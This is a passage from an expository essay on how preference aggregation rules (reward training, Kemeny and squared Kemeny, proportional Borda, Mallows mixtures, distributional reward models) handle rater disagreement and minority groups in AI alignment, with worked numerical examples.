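Real training limits how far the model can move from its starting point, so Gölz and colleagues compare each method with the best model within the same limit. Nash learning keeps its guarantee of $D$ for any starting model and any strength of the penalty for moving away from it. The proof is nearly the same because the trained model still wins at least half the time against every model within the limit.

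Reward training can do far worse than before. Its distortion can grow exponentially with $\eta$, and if the developer chooses the two responses in each pair jointly instead of drawing them independently, there is no limit at all. Their construction also works with moderate numbers. Let $\eta$ be 4.6 and suppose that 4% of raters disagree with the rest:

| Response | Utility for 96% of raters | Utility for 4% of raters | Average utility | Win share against Z |
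|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | 4.6% |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 4.9% |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | n/a |

X is about five times as useful as Y on average, but Y does slightly better against Z than X does because Y's few supporters strongly prefer it. If Z appears in the comparisons more than about 125 times as often as X or Y, nearly all the evidence about X and Y comes from their comparisons with Z, and the reward model gives Y the higher score.

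This does no harm if the language model can learn to give Z. But if the starting model almost never gives Z, and the penalty is too strong for training to change that, the model can only choose between X and Y, and training moves it towards Y. Z, which dominated the comparisons, has then determined the order of X and Y even though the model almost never gives it.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces the exponential loss to this mismatch between the responses raters compare and those the starting model gives. If the two sets of responses have the same distribution, the distortion of reward training with capped rewards grows only in proportion to $\eta$, which matches the best possible guarantee up to a constant factor. If the distributions differ, the distortion in a representative case also grows in proportion to the logarithm of how far they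 differ.

Their result makes reward training look much safer, provided that the comparisons are of responses from the model being trained. Many projects reuse comparisons of other models' responses, as Olmo 3's developers did when they paired answers from a large model with answers from a small one. Developers can reduce the mismatch by collecting new comparisons of their own model's responses. This costs more than reusing an old dataset but doesn't require a new voting rule or a more difficult training method.

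### Asking raters for more

The remaining loss comes from the questions, so the most direct remedy is to change them. In some datasets, raters say whether a response is slightly or much better. Their answers give information about strength of preference, but one rater's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", as the psychiatrists' different use of the same scale suggests.

Having each rater judge a pair twice can also help the developer distinguish populations with the same win rate. Take the two populations in which y wins 60% of the time, and suppose a rater's errors on the two judgments are independent. If everyone prefers y by 0.405, a rater's two answers match 52% of the time. If four fifths prefer y by 1.10 and one fifth oppose it by 10, the two answers match 70% of the time.

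Repeating the question doesn't show how strong the strongest preferences are, though. If the fifth of raters who prefer the rival response had a gap of 4 instead of 10, the answers would still match 69% of the time, but the average would favour y. The developer could learn more by making the rival worse in steps and asking the same raters to compare each version with y. Those with a gap of 4 would switch to y long before those with a gap of 10.

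Halpern and colleagues show formally that when raters' preferences depend on known features of the responses, two comparisons per rater, but not one, are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, under mild conditions on its structure. The developer can then optimise average utility or a goal that gives more weight to raters who are badly off.

They also describe work showing that asking raters to pick the best of three responses identifies essentially the full distribution, again under structural assumptions. Raters have more to read than with a pair, but the method doesn't require a record of who answered what, so it could suit projects that keep their raters anonymous.

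Response times are even easier to collect, because labelling software can record them without asking raters anything extra. People tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option, but raters comparing language models' responses spend much of their time reading. A fast answer could therefore come from a strong preference, a short response or a careless rater. Developers would have to account for length and check each rater's consistency before treating speed as a sign of strong preference.

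## Checking for minorities and split opinion

Some raters disagree with the majority in the same way on every prompt of a certain kind, so a single target order can overrule them every time. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback teaches the assistant to mention the grant less often. This helps most users slightly but badly hurts the students who need the money.

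### Two camps and one order

In the earlier example with 50 raters, 30 rank the responses B, R, G and 20 rank them R, G, B. Kemeny's rule returns the larger group's ranking, B, R, G. It does this whenever more than half the raters submit the same ranking, because that ranking then has a majority on every pair. Borda's rule returns R, B, G, a compromise between the two groups.

Borda's rule produces a compromise here only because the camps agree that R is better than G. Suppose instead that 60% of raters rank five responses a, b, c, d, e and 40% rank them in the reverse order. The average ranks run from 2.6 for a to 3.4 for e, so Borda's rule also returns the larger camp's order. Lederer (2025), in *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation*, notes that most classic rules do the same even when the split is 51–49.

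The squared Kemeny rule gives the smaller camp some weight. It picks the order $c$ that minimises the total squared distance to the raters' rankings:

$$\min_c \sum_{v=1}^{n} d(\sigma_v, c)^2$$

In 1959, John Kemeny proposed the rule that now bears his name and a second rule, which picks the ranking with the smallest sum of squared swap distances to the raters' rankings. Later researchers mostly ignored the second rule. Of the 50 raters, 30 chose B, R, G and 20 are two swaps away from it, so its squared total is 20 × 2² = 80. All 50 are one swap away from R, B, G, so that ranking wins with a total of 50.

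*The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (Lederer, Peters and Wąs, 2024) proves that when raters submit just two different rankings, the squared Kemeny ranking agrees with each camp on a share of the disputed pairs proportional to the camp's size, up to rounding. With the two opposed camps, it agrees with the larger camp on six of the ten pairs and with the smaller camp on four. Squaring the distances makes the rule behave like a mean, whereas Kemeny's rule behaves like a median.

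They also ranked 25 cities by income per head (40% of the weight), air quality (30%) and sunshine (30%). Kemeny's top seven were the seven richest cities in order of income, although income had less than half the weight. Under Kemeny, a richer city loses a pairwise comparison only if the other city has both better air quality and more sunshine. The squared rule moved Zurich from third to tenth and Dublin from fourth to eleventh, since both have little sunshine.

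Dividing the pairs proportionally does not determine which pairs each camp wins. For the opposed camps, 20 orders tie under squared Kemeny. One of them is e, a, b, c, d, which puts the smaller camp's favourite first. Another is a, d, e, b, c, which puts that camp's least favourite first. Preference training strongly promotes the top response, so these two orders would produce very different models.

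Lederer's Proportional Sequential Borda rule builds the order from the top by repeatedly placing the Borda winner next and reducing each ranking's weight according to how much it contributed to that win. With the opposed camps, a comes first, and only the larger camp loses weight. The smaller camp then has enough weight to put e second. The full order is a, e, b, d, c, which again splits the pairs six to four but also puts each camp's favourite in the top two.

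### What proportional rules give up

Proportional rules don't always rank a Condorcet winner first. In the 50-rater example, B beats each of the other two responses by majority, but squared Kemeny ranks it second.

Proportional rules also give errors and attacks a share of the influence. If 80% of raters submit the ranking a, b, c, d, e and the other 20% collude to submit its reverse, squared Kemeny agrees with the colluders on two of the ten pairs, while Kemeny's rule agrees with them on none. A developer who thinks the dissenting 20% are mistaken should therefore avoid a proportional rule.

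Squared Kemeny is easier to manipulate too. Lederer and colleagues show that it lacks the partial protection against misreporting that Kemeny's rule offers. Squared Kemeny is also NP-hard to compute, even with four rankings, though their program handled up to 80 alternatives reasonably quickly.

Squared Kemeny isn't always proportional when raters submit more than two different rankings. With six alternatives, its output can be the exact reverse of a ranking that about 17% of raters hold. Lederer gives an example with seven alternatives in which a proportional output would agree with a ranking that has 10% of the weight on two of the 21 pairs. Squared Kemeny's output agrees with that ranking on only one pair, and the sequential Borda rule's output agrees on four.

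Lederer proves that the sequential rule always gives each ranking its proportional share of the pairs, rounded down. This guarantee covers raters who submit identical rankings, but real raters often submit different ones. Five responses form ten pairs, so if 50 raters submit 50 different rankings, each ranking is entitled to a fifth of a pair, which rounds down to zero.

Lederer also proves a guarantee for arbitrary groups, but it is weak because members may disagree with each other. With 16 responses and a group of 40% of the raters, it ensures only that members agree with the order on at least about a tenth of the pairs, on average.

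### Sharing influence across prompts

Many datasets have only two responses per prompt, so one camp must lose each disputed prompt completely, and the camps can share wins only across prompts. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *The End Justifies the Mean* for rules that score items by adding up weighted features. Each type of voter has an ideal set of weights, but the developer must choose one set to use every time. Under the paper's standard, a type making up 40% of voters, for example, should agree with the resulting rankings on at least 40% of pairs in the long run.

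Averaging the weights can fail this test completely. If two camps have exactly opposite preferences, the average points in the larger camp's direction, and the resulting ranking goes against the smaller camp on every pair of items. Baharav and colleagues instead treat each voter's weights as a direction and choose the direction that minimises the average squared angle to the voters'. They prove that this "angular mean" meets their standard if the items' features are spread evenly in all directions.

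To see how it works, suppose 60% of raters like long answers and 40% like short ones. Both camps also like warmth, but care about it only about a tenth as much as length. Their directions are 170 degrees apart. When features are spread evenly, agreement falls in proportion to the angle between two directions, which gives these results:

| Method | Agreement with larger camp | Agreement with smaller camp |
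|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 90% | 16% |
| Angular mean | 62% | 43% |

The angular mean does this by giving warmth more than three times as much weight as length. If two answers differ only in length, it still ranks the longer one higher every time. The smaller camp's 43% comes mainly from pairs decided by warmth, which neither camp cares much about. Overall agreement can therefore look fair even if one camp always loses on the question that divides them.

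### Auditing a target when groups are known

If developers have recorded which group each rater belongs to, they can audit a target order in four steps:

1. Compute each group's own consensus with the same rule that produced the target.
2. Measure the Kendall tau distance from the target to each group's consensus.
3. Find the average win share of the target's top response within each group, and record the lowest.
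4. Repeat the calculation with randomly chosen groups of the same sizes, to see how large the differences would be by chance.

For the 50 raters, the results for two possible targets are:

| Target order | Distance to larger camp | Distance to smaller camp | Top response's win share, larger camp | Top response's win share, smaller camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, R, G | 0 | 2 | 100% | 0% |
| R, B, G | 1 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

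The second target looks much fairer only because the audit includes G, a flawed copy of R. The worst-off group's win share rises from 0% to 50%, but R's 50% in the larger camp comes entirely from beating G, since everyone in that camp prefers B to R. If the developer removes G and repeats the audit, one camp has a win share of 0% whichever response ranks first. Developers should therefore remove near-copies before an audit.

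Developers should also report agreement separately for the pairs on which the groups disagree. Suppose two camps, one with 60% of the people and the other with 40%, agree on 80% of pairs, and the target follows the larger camp on the rest. The smaller camp then agrees with the target on 80% of pairs, twice its share of the people, but on none of the disputed pairs.

The comparison with random groups matters most for small groups. If two thirds of all raters prefer one response, a random group of five will have a majority for the other response 21% of the time. An audit of many small groups will therefore find apparent conflicts even if the groups have the same underlying preferences.

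Overall figures can hide differences between groups. In a 2024 survey that Chua and colleagues cite, young Malaysians split almost evenly, 49% to 48%, between keeping privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) and treating all races and religions equally. Yet 73% of young Malays supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia supported equal treatment. Group labels also miss disagreement within groups, so a model trained to give every young Malay the majority Malay view would be wrong for about a quarter of them.

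### Finding groups that nobody recorded

Raters may divide along lines that the developer didn't record, such as a taste for brevity. A mixture of Mallows models looks for such camps in the rankings themselves. It assumes that each rater belongs to one of $k$ groups, where group $g$ has a share $w_g$ of the raters and its own central ranking $c_g$:

$$P(\sigma) = \sum_{g=1}^{k} w_g\, \frac{\phi^{\,d(\sigma, c_g)}}{Z(\phi)}$$

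The usual method for fitting the model starts with a guessed central ranking for each group. It then estimates how likely each rater is to belong to each group, recomputes each group's Kemeny ranking with those probabilities as weights, updates the group sizes and dispersion, and repeats these steps until the estimates settle. The method can stop at a poor solution, so it helps to try several starting points.

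A two-group mixture fitted to the 50 raters' rankings has centres at B, R, G (60% of raters) and R, G, B (40%), with almost no dispersion. But adding groups never makes the best fit worse, and one group per distinct ranking fits perfectly. Developers should therefore choose the number of groups by how well the mixture predicts the rankings of raters they left out of the fit.

#### How much data a mixture needs

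Methods with proven guarantees came much later than the model. *Learning Mixtures of Ranking Models* (2014) gave the first polynomial-time method proven to recover two groups. *Efficiently Learning Mixtures of Mallows Models* (Liu and Moitra, 2018) extended this to any fixed number of groups.

Mao and Wu (2020), in *Learning Mixtures of Permutations*, then proved that the number of rankings needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of items, as it does for a single group. Noise is a much bigger obstacle. For equally large groups and a dispersion close to 1, they show that the number of rankings needed is proportional to

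$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\phi}\right)^{2\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2}$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The values of this expression are:

| Dispersion | One group | Two or three groups | Four to seven groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 | 625 | 15,625 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

These figures show how quickly the number of rankings needed grows with dispersion. Going from a dispersion of 0.8 to 0.9 takes four times as many rankings with one group and 16 times as many with two. The figures aren't numbers of raters, because the formula leaves out a constant that depends on the numbers of groups and items.

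Mao and Wu also give an explicit sample size that is sufficient for their algorithm, but it is far too large to use. With two groups, one factor alone is $e$ raised to a power of more than a trillion. A more practical approach is to simulate rankings from the fitted mixture, using the project's number of raters, and check how often a new fit recovers the same groups. If new fits often fail to recover them, the project has too few raters to rely on the groups it found.

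Most datasets also collect the wrong kind of data for detecting split opinion. Suppose half the raters rank three responses in the order a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a. Every pair then splits 50–50, so one comparison per rater can't distinguish this split from random guessing. If each rater instead compares a with b and b with c, half will choose a and b, and the other half will choose b and c. Raters who were guessing would produce all four combinations equally often. In general, two comparisons known to come from the same rater are enough in principle to identify two or three groups, and three are enough for four to seven groups.

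The result also depends on the kind of noise assumed. *Learning sparse mixtures of rankings from noisy information* (De, O'Donnell and Servedio, 2018) studies a version of the Mallows model that counts swaps of any two items, not just adjacent ones. At certain noise levels, two different mixtures can produce exactly the same distribution of rankings, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Mixtures of ordinary Mallows models don't have this problem.

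### Reward models that record disagreement

An ordinary reward model gives each response one score, so it can't indicate whether raters disagreed. In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which gives each response a whole distribution of scores. In one version, response $i$ has a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$. The probability that a rater prefers response 1 to response 2 is

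$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training chooses the means and standard deviations that make the raters' choices most probable. Another version gives a probability to each of several fixed scores instead.

They tested whether this could detect the conflict between the helpfulness and harmlessness labels in the HH dataset. As a measure of conflict, they used the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses:

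| Training data | Normal version | Fixed-score version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The share was lowest for the combined data in both versions, as expected if the method detects the conflict. But the normal version's figure for the combined data is the same as the fixed-score version's figure for harmlessness alone, so a single figure doesn't show that a dataset contains a conflict. Developers need to compare it with the figure for similar data that they know has no conflict.

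Siththaranjan and colleagues then penalised disputed responses by scoring each response at the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of the mean. They tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. The fixed-score version did so 32.1% of the time with the mean and 13.4% with the 1st percentile. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% either way, slightly below the ordinary model's 68.2%.

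This kind of caution suits harmful requests but can work against minorities. Suppose 20% of raters value a response at 10 and the rest value it at 0. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 4, so the normal version puts the 1st percentile at about −7.3, although nobody dislikes the response. Information about the Pell Grant could get a low score for this reason.

The spread also can't show why raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues count both erratic judgments and differences in values among its sources. Developers can use a wide distribution to find responses to examine, but they would still need repeated judgments to separate error from conflicting values.

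### Soft labels and ties

A soft label records the split between raters instead of the winner. If 60% of raters prefer response 1, the Bradley–Terry loss becomes

$$-0.6 \log \sigma(r_1 - r_2) - 0.4 \log \sigma(r_2 - r_1)$$

This is the average loss from training on each rater's label separately, so soft labels and pooled labels give the same reward model.

But the trained model won't necessarily give the two responses in those proportions. If the starting model gives them equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained model gives the majority's response 98% of the time. It would keep the 60–40 split only if $\beta$ were 1. A developer who wants the model's responses to reflect the split therefore has to adjust reinforcement learning as well as the labels.

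Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) provide some experimental evidence on keeping the split in opinion in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to predict how people in different countries would answer survey questions. They rewarded some versions for matching the share of people who chose each option, and others for matching only the ranking of the options.

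With rewards averaged across countries, training on shares (with a KL-divergence reward) gave a similarity of 0.91 to the target shares, where 1 is a perfect match. Training on order (with a Borda-style reward) gave 0.73, below the 0.82 from supervised fine-tuning alone. Training on shares therefore preserved much more information, and it recovered the order almost as well as training on order did, with average rank correlations of 0.40 and 0.42 respectively.

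The model in this experiment predicted opinions rather than answering users' questions. A more direct test would train the same model separately on majority, soft and individual labels from one set of raters. Chua and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ali and colleagues as evidence that the treatment of disagreement, along with choices such as the rating scale, can change how a trained model behaves.

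In Chua and colleagues' study, *Hidden Consensus*, the Malaysian raters accepted more than one of the three responses in 70% of cases, which is a reason to record ties. On a question about Gaza and solidarity at work, all three raters accepted a response with practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. A single-winner rule would keep only the practical advice.

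Choosing one winner per prompt also changed which response position looked strongest. Position A won on 57 prompts and position B on 36, although raters accepted B more often (220 times to 212). But 44 of the 107 prompts had a tie for first place, so the way the study broke ties could account for A's lead.

A stricter threshold gives a more cautious estimate of how many good answers choosing only one discards. On 21.5% of prompts, all three raters accepted at least two responses. If raters had accepted responses at random at the same overall rate, the figure would still have been about 18%. Even so, when raters accept both answers in a pair, recording a tie or leaving the pair out of training fits their judgments better than marking one as the loser.

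### Objectives that protect groups

Another option is to keep one model but change what it maximises. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how to maximise average welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. They measure welfare relative to choosing between two responses at random.

Suppose that 60% of people gain 2 points from getting response A instead of B, and the other 40% lose 1 point. The developer could choose among these policies:

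| Policy | How often the model gives A | Larger group | Smaller group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the average | 100% | +1.0 | −0.5 | +0.40 |
| Let no group lose more than 0.2 | 70% | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.16 |
| Maximise the worst-off group's welfare | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Protecting the worst-off group completely means choosing at random, which removes all the benefit to the larger group. A limit on harm lets the developer give up some of that protection to keep some of the benefit. But the calculation needs the size of each group's gains and losses, and ordinary pairwise votes contain little information about that. The calculation also gives raters a reason to exaggerate their gains and losses.

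Srewa and colleagues compared four such objectives in a survey experiment using federated learning, in which each group keeps its own data and sends only rewards to a central server. The groups were countries, and the questions came from Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes. For each country, a small local model predicted people's answers and scored the main model's outputs. The server then combined the countries' scores by taking their average, minimum or maximum, or by an adaptive method that gives more weight to countries the model has served badly so far.

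When the task was to rank the survey options and the reward was Borda-style, the results were:

| Method | Average score | Worst-off country's score | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.92 |

The adaptive method had the highest average score and fairness index, but the worst-off country did slightly better under the plain average. Srewa and colleagues say the adaptive method helped the worst-off groups most, with a score of 0.61, but in their table that figure is the average across countries. Even rewarding only the minimum score didn't help the worst-off country. The differences are small, and the table includes no measure of variation between training runs.

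The fairness index measures only how similar the countries' scores are, so it can be high even when the model does badly for every country. In a related test, models trained with an all-or-nothing reward had an index of 1.00 but produced exactly the right ranking less than 30% of the time. All the scores also compare the model with the local predictors, not directly with people's survey answers. An audit should therefore report the worst-off group's own score and check it against real judgments from that group.

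### More than one order

Developers can also keep several orders. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) studies how to summarise many rankings with just a few. Under one of its standards, the fraction of chosen rankings that place one option above another should roughly match the fraction of voters who prefer that option. For the 50 raters, three copies of B, R, G and two of R, G, B would reproduce every win share exactly. A single order can only put each response above or below another, so it turns every win share into 0% or 100%.

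Several rankings are most useful when the developer can match them to users. A user who likes short answers can say so, and a steerable model can then follow the ranking of raters with the same taste. The college assistant could ask about family income before deciding whether to mention the Pell Grant. In both cases the answer mainly affects the person who asked, so one user's choice doesn't limit another's.

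Matching needs enough data from each group to estimate that group's order, which is a serious problem for small minorities. The developer also has to learn something about the user, and may guess wrongly from a group label. Matching doesn't work for a decision that affects many people, such as a policy for allocating donated kidneys, because everyone has to live with the same result.

### When to keep a single order

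Even a steerable model needs a default for users who haven't stated a preference. Ties, soft labels and distributions preserve information about disagreement, but the model still has to give some answer each time. A single ranking makes the developer's choice explicit, and a model that follows it is easier to test than one whose behaviour varies.

Raters may also agree enough that the choice of rule hardly matters. Baharav and colleagues compared five rules on three real preference datasets, including one about distributing donated food. Voters' preferences in the original data were similar, and every rule easily met the proportional standard. The rules differed clearly only when the researchers selected subsets with more disagreement. On those subsets, the sequential Borda rule did best, and the angular mean did much better than the ordinary average. Because the standard counts all pairs,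 including undisputed ones, a rule could meet it even if some voters lost most of the disputed pairs. Still, a developer whose audit finds no consistent disagreement has little reason to adopt a more complicated rule.

Finally, some dissent shouldn't get a proportional share of the model's behaviour. A factual error shouldn't appear in 20% of answers because 20% of raters missed it. The HH dataset gives a more serious example. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on harmlessness. A model that split its behaviour between those two standards would answer some dangerous requests. Developers need to decide which disagreements are open to compromise before they choose a rule for sharing influence.
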